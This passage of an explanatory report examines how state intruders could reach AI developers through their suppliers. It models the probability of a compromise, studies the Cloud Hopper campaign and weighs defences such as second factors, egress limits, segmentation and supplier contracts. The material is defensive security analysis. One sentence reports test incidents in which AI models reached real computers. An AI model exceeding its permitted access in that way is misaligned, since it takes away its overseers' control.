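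If r is only 50%, the chance never exceeds 2%. It already reaches 1.7% after three years, so it can rise by only about 0.3 percentage points more.

If the developer has 20 suppliers and break-ins at them are independent, the chance that an intruder is inside at least one is 1 − (1 − x(t))^20.

| Yearly chance of a break-in (p) | Retention (r) | At least one of 20 compromised after 3 years | After 10 years |
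|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 44% | 80% |
| 1% | 50% | 29% | 33% |
| 5% | 95% | 95% | over 99% |
| 5% | 50% | 82% | 85% |

The chance that somebody breaks into at least one supplier during the ten years is about 87% in both of the first two rows. The rows differ in whether the intruder still has access at the end. A long lead time matters mainly when the intruder keeps access. Seven more years nearly double the intruder's chances when retention is high, but add four percentage points when it is low.

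The last row, by contrast, shows that if break-ins are easy enough, the intruder will probably have access to some supplier whenever they want it, and so has little reason to break in early.

The evidence on annual retention is mixed. HP's intruders kept returning for at least five years. An intruder has a 77% chance of lasting that long if retention is 95%, and a 3% chance if it is 50%, so retention at HP was probably high. But HP's case became famous partly because it lasted so long, so it may not be typical. Visma found its intruders in 18 days, and the intrusions that Google described in 2025 suggest retention of only about 40%. With that figure and a p of 1%, the chance that an intruder is inside at least one of 20 suppliers is 27% after three years and 28% after ten.

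All these inputs are assumptions, and some of the simplifications greatly affect the result. The suppliers are not really independent, because many of them use the same software. In the extreme case, one flaw would expose all 20. The chance of at least one compromised supplier after ten years would then fall from 80% to 7.7%, but an intruder who succeeded would have access to all 20. The real situation is somewhere between full independence and this extreme, and a flaw in widely used software also makes each supplier easier to break into.

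Only some suppliers offer a path into the developer. If five of the 20 do, the ten-year chance that an intruder is inside one of them is 33% with high retention and 9% with low retention. The intruder would still have to get from that supplier into the developer.

The most misleading assumption may be that x(0) is zero, meaning that every supplier is clean on the day the developer hires it. HP had intruders by January 2010, so a client that signed up in 2011 hired a compromised provider. If intruders have been attacking the same suppliers for decades, each supplier is already close to its ceiling. With high retention, a developer that hired 20 of them would have a 97% chance of hiring at least one compromised supplier.

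In that case, the developer's age does not affect whether its suppliers are compromised. Hiring them early would still be dangerous, because the intruder could move into the developer's own network while hardly anybody was watching it. The argument about hiring suppliers early is therefore much stronger for those that can log in to a young developer's systems than for those that only hold its data.

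### Published breach rates

The best-known breach statistics come from an annual report by the telecoms company Verizon. Verizon (2026) published the latest edition in May, using data from 2025. According to the National Law Review, third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches it covers, up 60% in a year. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports that the share had doubled the year before, from 15% to 30%.

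The 48% figure is the share of breaches that involved a supplier, not the chance that a supplier will cause a breach. If 20 out of 1,000 companies suffer a breach in a year, ten of them through a supplier, the share is 50% and a company's chance of being breached through a supplier is 1%. If 200 companies suffer a breach, 100 of them through a supplier, the share is still 50%, but the chance is 10%. The latest edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Calculating p would also require the number of suppliers that could have appeared in the data but did not.

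*Attacks on Tech Firms Behind Most Third-Party Data Breach Victims* (Coker, 2026) reports a higher figure from the consultancy Kroll, which found that third-party breaches had affected 69% of data breach victims in the past year. This need not contradict Verizon's figure, because one break-in at a supplier can create hundreds of victims. Kroll's figure is also a share, so it doesn't provide a value for p either.

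These statistics do support the doubt about independence. Verizon found that software flaws accounted for 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. A flaw can expose every company that runs the program, whereas a stolen password usually gives access to only one.

Stubbs and colleagues found that Cloud Hopper affected five of the world's ten biggest technology service providers. As a rough estimate, each of the ten had about a 16% chance per year of being broken into if the break-ins were spread over the four years from 2014 to 2017, or about 8% if they were spread over the eight years from 2010, when the oldest infections at HP began.

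Even the lower figure is far above the 1% in the example. At 8% a year and with high retention, a single large outsourcer has a 46% chance of being compromised after ten years. That is about the same risk as eight of the example's suppliers combined, and the outsourcer is also the supplier most likely to have administrator accounts.

For a small labelling vendor, a 1% risk may be too high an estimate at first, because a vendor with unknown clients has little to attract a spy. The risk probably grows as its clients become famous. This weakens the case for an early break-in, since intruders have least reason to attack a supplier when its clients are easiest to enter.

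### Whether APT10 was waiting for anything

Cloud Hopper is a poor example of patience in one respect. As far as anyone knows, APT10 took what was useful at the time, and there is no public evidence that it entered any company expecting it to become valuable years later. Ericsson, for example, was competing with China's Huawei to build 5G mobile networks while the intruders were searching its systems. Alastair MacGibbon, a former Australian cyber security adviser, described the campaign to Stubbs and colleagues as theft "for the purpose of advancing an economy".

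The deliberate silences in the Australian case and in one that Google investigated also lasted months, far less than the several years an attacker would wait for a start-up to grow.

This is a good objection to the idea of a spy who lies in wait, but an intruder can be in place early without waiting. Someone who breaks into an outsourcer to steal from its current clients also gains a way into its future ones, and the current clients alone justify the effort.

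APT10's targets changed over time, so access it gained for one purpose could later serve another. PwC UK and BAE Systems describe how the group moved from American defence, technology and telecoms companies to many industries around the world.

Cost is unlikely to deter a capable state. RAND's level 4 is designed to stop operations involving up to 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the leading countries can run more than 100 such operations a year. Keeping access to a few labelling vendors would use a small part of that capacity, particularly if the intruder only had to check occasionally that the passwords still worked.

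### Limited rights and changing suppliers

Most of an AI developer's suppliers have no administrator accounts on its systems, and this is the biggest difference from Cloud Hopper. An intruder who breaches one of these suppliers still has to find a way into the developer's systems.

Limited rights have still been enough for intruders in some well-known cases. RAND's examples include the American retailer Target, where intruders entered the network through the heating and ventilation system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. Intruders broke into the US Office of Personnel Management with a credential stolen from a subcontractor. In 2022, intruders got into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of its vendors, and could then reach 366 companies.

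In these cases, the supplier had some connection to its client that the intruder could start from. A labelling vendor whose workers log in to the developer's platform also has a connection, though a much narrower one. A recruiting platform usually has none, and an intruder there could at best learn whom to approach or impersonate, so the comparison with Cloud Hopper mostly fails for such suppliers.

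Young companies also change quickly. A developer may replace much of its software, move its servers and drop several suppliers in its first five years, and any of these changes could accidentally end an intruder's access. In the worked example, replacing a fifth of the suppliers each year cuts retention from 95% to 76%. The ten-year chance of at least one compromised supplier then falls from 80% to 54%.

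That improvement depends on the new suppliers not being compromised. If intruders attack labelling vendors in general, a new vendor is about as likely to be compromised as the old one, so changing vendors achieves little. Changing vendors helps more against an intruder who targeted this particular developer, because the intruder has to start again.

Rebuilding the developer's own systems is more reliable because it removes footholds on the old machines, but only if the developer doesn't reuse its old passwords or supplier connections.

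### The size of the weights

Model weights are harder to steal than most of what APT10 took. RAND noted in 2024 that some leading models already filled a terabyte or more. Weights are also stored on a limited number of servers, so a developer can monitor and restrict what leaves them.

How much a model's size protects it from theft depends on how tightly the developer limits outgoing data. RAND gives the example of a server that lets out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to copy. With no limit, an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in a little over two hours.

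RAND also suggests a looser limit of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 such accounts, but this could fail against an intruder with administrator rights. Copying the model would take more than 80 years through one stolen account, but 20 months through all 50. RAND warns that a capable model may need only a shortened version of each number in the weights. At a quarter of the usual length, the theft through all 50 accounts would take five months, and intruders have stayed undetected for longer than that. An overall cap on the server would stop them, and RAND suggests limiting the total to less than 1% of the weights' size a year.

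The weights are reasonably safe from a distant supplier if the developer enforces a strict overall limit, but less safe from an outsourcer that can change the limit or the accounts it applies to.

Know-how is much easier to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a few lines of code, a diagram or a short technical conversation can be enough to pass on a valuable method. Suppliers already hold much of this material. The paper's list of relevant vendors includes cloud companies, security tools that can read a developer's code, and services such as Slack, GitHub and Notion, where staff discuss and store their work. An intruder who breaches one of these vendors may not need to enter the developer's network.

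Such methods are valuable but become outdated quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a competitor using methods two years old would need about eight times as much computing power to get the same result. A single theft therefore loses value fast, and an intruder who wants to keep up needs lasting access. The comparison with Cloud Hopper holds better for methods than for weights, because APT10's targets also kept producing new material worth returning for.

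### No public case of stolen weights

No public case shows an intruder going through a supplier to steal the complete weights of a leading developer's unreleased model. RAND counted one leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two, involving Meta and the French company Mistral. Both leaks came from outsiders to whom the companies had given copies. They are evidence that a developer loses control of copies it hands out, but not that spies used its suppliers.

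The closest case is the break-in at Fireworks AI in October 2026, where the intruder reached incomplete weights belonging to some of the company's clients. The clients kept these weights on Fireworks' servers, so the intruder didn't have to enter the clients' own networks. Fireworks has not said whose weights they were. The case shows that intruders can reach model weights through a supplier, but it falls far short of the theft of a leading model.

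The lack of a public case is some evidence that such thefts are rare, but it is stronger evidence about thefts by criminals than about thefts by spies. Criminals tend to publish or sell what they steal, so a model they stole would probably come to light, whereas a state could secretly run one on its own computers. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check this, and the experts were not talking about AI developers in particular. But Cloud Hopper itself had probably been running for about three years before anyone published a report on it.

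## Measures that close the route through a supplier

Stealing from a client through its supplier takes several steps, and a defender can block any of them. In October 2018 the US government published *Using Rigorous Credential Control to Mitigate Trusted Network Exploitation*, a CISA alert that pairs each stage of such an intrusion with countermeasures. The Australian Signals Directorate, which includes the ACSC, published one guide for clients and another for providers on 21 December. CISA admitted that there was "no single proven threat response", but hoped that several layers of defence would delay intruders long enough for somebody to notice them.

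### Keeping intruders out of the supplier

A client has least control over the first step, the break-in, because it happens on another company's network. ASD's *Questions to ask managed service providers* suggests asking, for example, whether a provider monitors its systems and has prepared for an incident. HPE could probably have answered yes to both in 2015, so the answers mean little without proof. ASD (2018) therefore advises clients to ask for evidence, to have the provider explain how it administers a customer's network, and to talk to the provider's other customers. These checks take only time, but they would probably not have exposed the intruders at HPE, which was giving some customers false all-clears.

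Providers can limit the damage from an intrusion by keeping their clients' systems separate. In its guide for providers, ASD (2018) describes web hosting companies where intruders got in through one client's vulnerable site and then took over every site on the service. Separate systems prevent this but cost more than shared ones.

A supplier can also keep less information about its clients. *How to Reduce Risk of Third-Party Integrators* (Hale, 2026) summarises advice from CISA and the FBI about firms that install and run industrial control systems. In spring 2025, foreign intruders searched the network of one such American firm for words like "customers" and packed about 800 files, apparently to steal them. The files included diagrams and details of customers' equipment. The customers' login controls could not have protected these files, because they were on the supplier's machines.

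Clients don't always know what software a supplier uses on their systems. When intruders were exploiting N-central in August 2026, ACSC told smaller businesses to ask their providers whether they used it. CISA and the FBI recommend requesting a list of everything the supplier installs, including how it connects and gets updates. A client with a current list could have immediately asked whether the provider had patched N-central.

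### Making a stolen password insufficient

A second login factor is something a user needs besides a password, such as a hardware token. An intruder who copies a provider's passwords can't copy the physical tokens its engineers carry. The client should check the second factor itself and decide which tokens to accept, because an intruder who controls the provider's login system might be able to register a new one. Tokens are cheap, and most of the cost is in replacing lost ones and adapting old software that doesn't support them.

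A second factor can still fail. An intruder who controls an engineer's computer can wait for the engineer to log in and then use the open connection. A caller can persuade a help desk to reset the second factor, as allegedly happened at Clorox. Some systems accept a password alone when the service that checks the second factor is unavailable. Seven agencies from five countries warned about this setting in CISA's *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers*, published in May 2022 and since archived.

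Programs that log in by themselves are a larger gap. Jones (2026), in *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients*, reports that an intruder was entering providers' Microsoft cloud accounts with stolen application secrets, which work much like API keys. The security firm Todyl found that the intruder had got into 27 organisations, including clients of the providers. The intruder's scripts were easy to notice because they logged in in bursts of 24 logins in ten seconds, but a more patient intruder could have slowed them down. Clients can give each program only the access it needs and replace its secret regularly, though replacing a secret can break services that still use the old one.

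If a provider uses separate accounts for each client, intruders who steal a password from one client cannot use it to get into another. The 2022 advisory tells providers not to reuse administrator credentials. Separate accounts are inexpensive, but they help much less if intruders take the provider's whole directory, as they did at HP, because the passwords for all the accounts may be in it.

Standing access lets an intruder use a stolen password at any time. ASD suggests blocking the provider by default and opening access at an agreed time for a particular job. If the provider needs four hours a week, its account works for about 2% of the week. CISA also offers the weaker option of limiting accounts to working hours, when somebody can monitor them. With a 40-hour week, the account is usable 24% of the time.

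If the client opens the provider's access only for each job, somebody at the client has to be available to do so, even when a server fails at night. A company may be tempted to keep an emergency account permanently active instead, but an intruder could steal that account too. The client should also create or confirm the job tickets itself, because an intruder inside the provider could forge a convincing one.

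### Containing an intruder who gets in

APT10 looked for jump servers inside providers because they led to clients. ASD advises clients to have a provider's staff work from a dedicated jump server with restricted access to critical servers, and suggests putting it inside the client's network. The client then controls the logs and can stop all the provider's work by shutting down one machine. But an intruder who takes over the jump server can reach everything the provider manages, so the client has to patch and watch it carefully. The provider may also charge more, because its engineers can no longer use the same tools for every client.

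Segmenting a network means dividing it into parts and allowing only necessary connections between them. ASD had seen intruders move from a provider's workstations to a client's domain controllers in other countries, and it advises clients not to trust a provider's connection to systems the provider doesn't manage. Domain controllers are hard to isolate because most Windows machines need them to check logins. A company has to allow those checks while blocking remote control of the servers, and then test that everything else still works.

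Temporary rights also help. ASD recommends that the group of accounts with full control over a Windows network normally be empty, with administrators joining for a limited time to do a job. Anyone who steals an administrator's password at another time gets a much weaker account, unless they can also approve their own request to join the group.

### Limiting outgoing data

CISA advises companies to watch for unusual outgoing traffic and for compression tools. The latter would have been a relevant sign of APT10, which habitually packed files into archives. The monitoring has to include the connection to the provider, because APT10 took data out that way. The 2022 advisory recommends sending all traffic between client and provider through one dedicated connection, so the client can measure and limit it in one place.

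Limits on how fast data can leave a network work best for large files such as model weights. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had begun imposing such limits on the systems that hold its weights. It called these controls preliminary, but expected the limits to become low enough that a thief would find it very hard to copy the weights before being noticed. Introducing the limits had also forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems.

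Researchers who need to move large files will ask for exceptions, and intruders can use those exceptions too. Anthropic listed reducing exceptions to its security controls among the work it still had to do.

### Preventing a return

Responders need old logs to find every foothold. ASD repeats ACSC's advice to keep logs for at least 18 months, while the 2022 advisory recommends keeping the most important ones for only six months. Six months of logs would barely have reached back to the first login in the Australian case.

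Keeping logs for a long time mainly requires storage. Old entries are often lost because computers overwrite them when a log reaches its default size. Intruders can also alter logs, as somebody did at Ericsson, so the client should send copies to a central store that the provider's accounts cannot change.

A password change can also expose an intruder because, as CISA and its partners noted, a failed login just afterward may come from someone trying a stolen password. They suggested telling staff about the change without using the company's network, so that intruders don't learn of it. Such failed logins might well have exposed APT10's "Tuesday team", which tested stolen passwords. The method fails if keystroke-recording malware is still running.

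Clients also need a rehearsed way to cut a supplier off. CISA and the FBI advise critical infrastructure operators to practise running their systems manually and to avoid depending too heavily on one supplier. A client could close a supplier's accounts and connections on a quiet day and see what stops working. This disrupts work for a few hours, but a company that has never tried it may hesitate during a real intrusion.

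Sometimes the supplier itself decides to suspend a service. ConnectWise suspended its Cloud Backup service in October 2026 while an attacker was targeting Microsoft 365 users (Jones, 2026, *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users*). Clients that relied on the service would have needed an alternative.

Closing the supplier's accounts may not be enough. N-able found that intruders' tunnels remained after the intruders had lost access to N-central. The rehearsal should therefore include a search for programs and connections that the supplier's tools have left behind. Clients should repeat this search when a contract ends, because they may also forget to disable the supplier's accounts then.

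### The login of 19 September 2016

The intruders in the Australian case used a genuine support account and connected from the provider's address. The table assumes that they had stolen the account's password, which ACSC does not confirm, and that each measure was working properly.

| Measure | Effect on the login | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Second factor checked by the client | Probably stopped it | The password alone would not have worked |
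| Access opened only for a job | Stopped it, unless a job was open | The account would have been off |
| Segmented network | Stopped it, if the provider did not manage this server | The provider's network could not have reached the server |
| Client-owned jump server | Stopped the direct login | The intruders would have had to enter the jump server first, perhaps with the same password |
| Logins compared with job tickets | Exposed it | There would probably have been no matching ticket |
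| 18 months of logs | Exposed it only later | Logs help investigators after somebody raises the alarm |
| Access limited to working hours | Probably none | It was a Monday, and APT10's hours overlapped with Australian office hours |
| Separate account for each client | Probably none | The company had already given the provider an account |
| Limits on outgoing data | None | The intruders were coming in |

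A second authentication factor would have been the best single defence, but only if the company required it for the provider's connection. Many companies require one from employees working from home but not for connections from a supplier's office, which would have let the intruders in.

ACSC also recommended application control, which allows only approved programs to run. This might have blocked the PlugX malware that followed 25 seconds after the login, but it would not have stopped the login itself, and the intruders would still have had a working password. They installed RedLeaves the following April using a method that may get around such defences.

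Once the intruders had copied the account database on 25 November, the company would have needed a second factor for its own staff too.

### Contract terms

A contract can oblige a supplier to warn its client where the law doesn't. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures*, last updated in June 2025, requires notice within 48 hours of an actual or suspected incident involving OpenAI's data. The definition of data covers any information a supplier receives from OpenAI, which would probably include passwords. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, updated in June 2026, shortens the deadline to 24 hours for firms that provide professional services to OpenAI or on its behalf.

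ASD recommends a broader clause, which would require a provider to report an intrusion into the systems it uses to manage a client, even without evidence that anyone had touched the client's data. Such a clause could have helped HPE's clients, since APT10 often left little proof of theft. OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct*, updated in October 2026, comes closer to this by including compromised systems and serious vulnerabilities. All these clauses still depend on the supplier detecting the intrusion.

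OpenAI also forbids its professional-services firms from telling third parties about incidents involving OpenAI's or its customers' data or systems, unless OpenAI directs them to or the law requires it. OpenAI has good reasons to control such notices, but the rule could delay a warning to a firm's other clients, who may have the same intruder on their networks.

Audit rights let a client check whether a supplier keeps its promises. OpenAI has the right to inspect a supplier's records and premises during the contract and for a year afterwards. An inspector can find out whether a supplier requires two-factor authentication, but is unlikely to find an intruder the supplier's own staff have missed. Thorough inspections also take more people than a young company has.

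Professional-services firms working for OpenAI need written approval before giving a subcontractor access to OpenAI's data or systems. Other suppliers must hold their subcontractors to equally strict contracts and name the critical ones on request. Neither rule would necessarily have prevented the Mercor breach, which came through free software. Staff at the professional-services firms also need OpenAI's permission to do similar work for another AI lab at the same time, though their firm can serve both labs with different people.

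When a contract ends, OpenAI can choose whether a supplier deletes, destroys or returns its data, and the supplier must certify that it has done so. The professional-services terms are less cautious, because they require firms to keep confidential data for seven years unless the contract or a data handling plan sets another period. This may be for legal or accounting reasons, but it gives an intruder years of old material to search.

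OpenAI is large enough to set terms like these. A start-up that buys standard software usually has to accept the supplier's contract, so it may do better to choose a supplier that already offers acceptable terms.

### What AI developers promise and what they do

Anthropic's 2025 report describes ASL-3, a set of protections for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Employees who need access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Partners that run Anthropic's models must have equivalent controls. However, Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly to stop criminals and untargeted state attacks, and excluded attackers like APT10 from its scope.

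Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that all developers of models with more dangerous abilities reach roughly RAND's security level 4, the first level meant to stop a group like APT10. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Its own plans include keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for threats, but it describes such plans as public goals rather than hard commitments.

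None of the published policies described here commits a developer to meeting RAND's level 3 rule that every supplier with access to sensitive material must be as secure as the developer. A separate group, the SL5 Task Force, is working on how developers could reach level 5.

Outsiders have little evidence of how well developers carry out their policies. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked on security, and that it held several certifications that require outside audits. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company had begun two ambitious security research projects by April 2026. The company removes some details from the public version to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but makes progress harder to judge.

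In April 2026, people with a contractor's credentials used Mythos Preview, and this is the best-known evidence against Anthropic's supplier controls. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls it perhaps the most significant of several recent incidents at the company, and urges developers to commit jointly to stronger security. The incident does not show that Anthropic broke its ASL-3 security standard, which focuses on theft of the model weights.

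Anthropic also announced stricter requirements for the outside organisations involved in its cybersecurity tests, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. It did so in August 2026, when it resumed external testing after incidents in which its models had reached real computers.

OpenAI publishes more detailed supplier terms, but little public evidence shows how it enforces them. The 2025 terms presumably applied to Mercor when an intruder broke in the following March. It is not publicly known whether Mercor met the 48-hour deadline or whether OpenAI had ever audited Mercor.

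### What to do while the company is small

A young company should start keeping logs before taking other measures, because it can't create them later and storage for a few dozen machines is cheap. If it waits until it trains its first valuable model, it will have no record of an intruder who arrived two years earlier.

Segmentation is also much easier at the start. One engineer can work out which of the 190 possible pairs among twenty machines need to communicate, but two thousand machines have almost two million pairs, and by then some connections will belong to old systems that nobody understands. Second factors and separate supplier accounts are also easier to introduce before people and software depend on simpler logins.

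A small company can also grant suppliers access manually for each job, since it has few suppliers and probably knows their engineers by name. If it waits to start this until it has hundreds of suppliers, it will need special software and staff to handle requests at night.

Other measures can wait. Strict limits on outgoing data and two-person approval slow down a small team and bring little benefit until it has model weights worth protecting. Negotiating contract terms can also wait, because the team may get better terms once it is a larger customer.

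A company that neglected these measures can still rebuild its systems before it trains a valuable model, but rebuilding costs far more than adopting the measures early.
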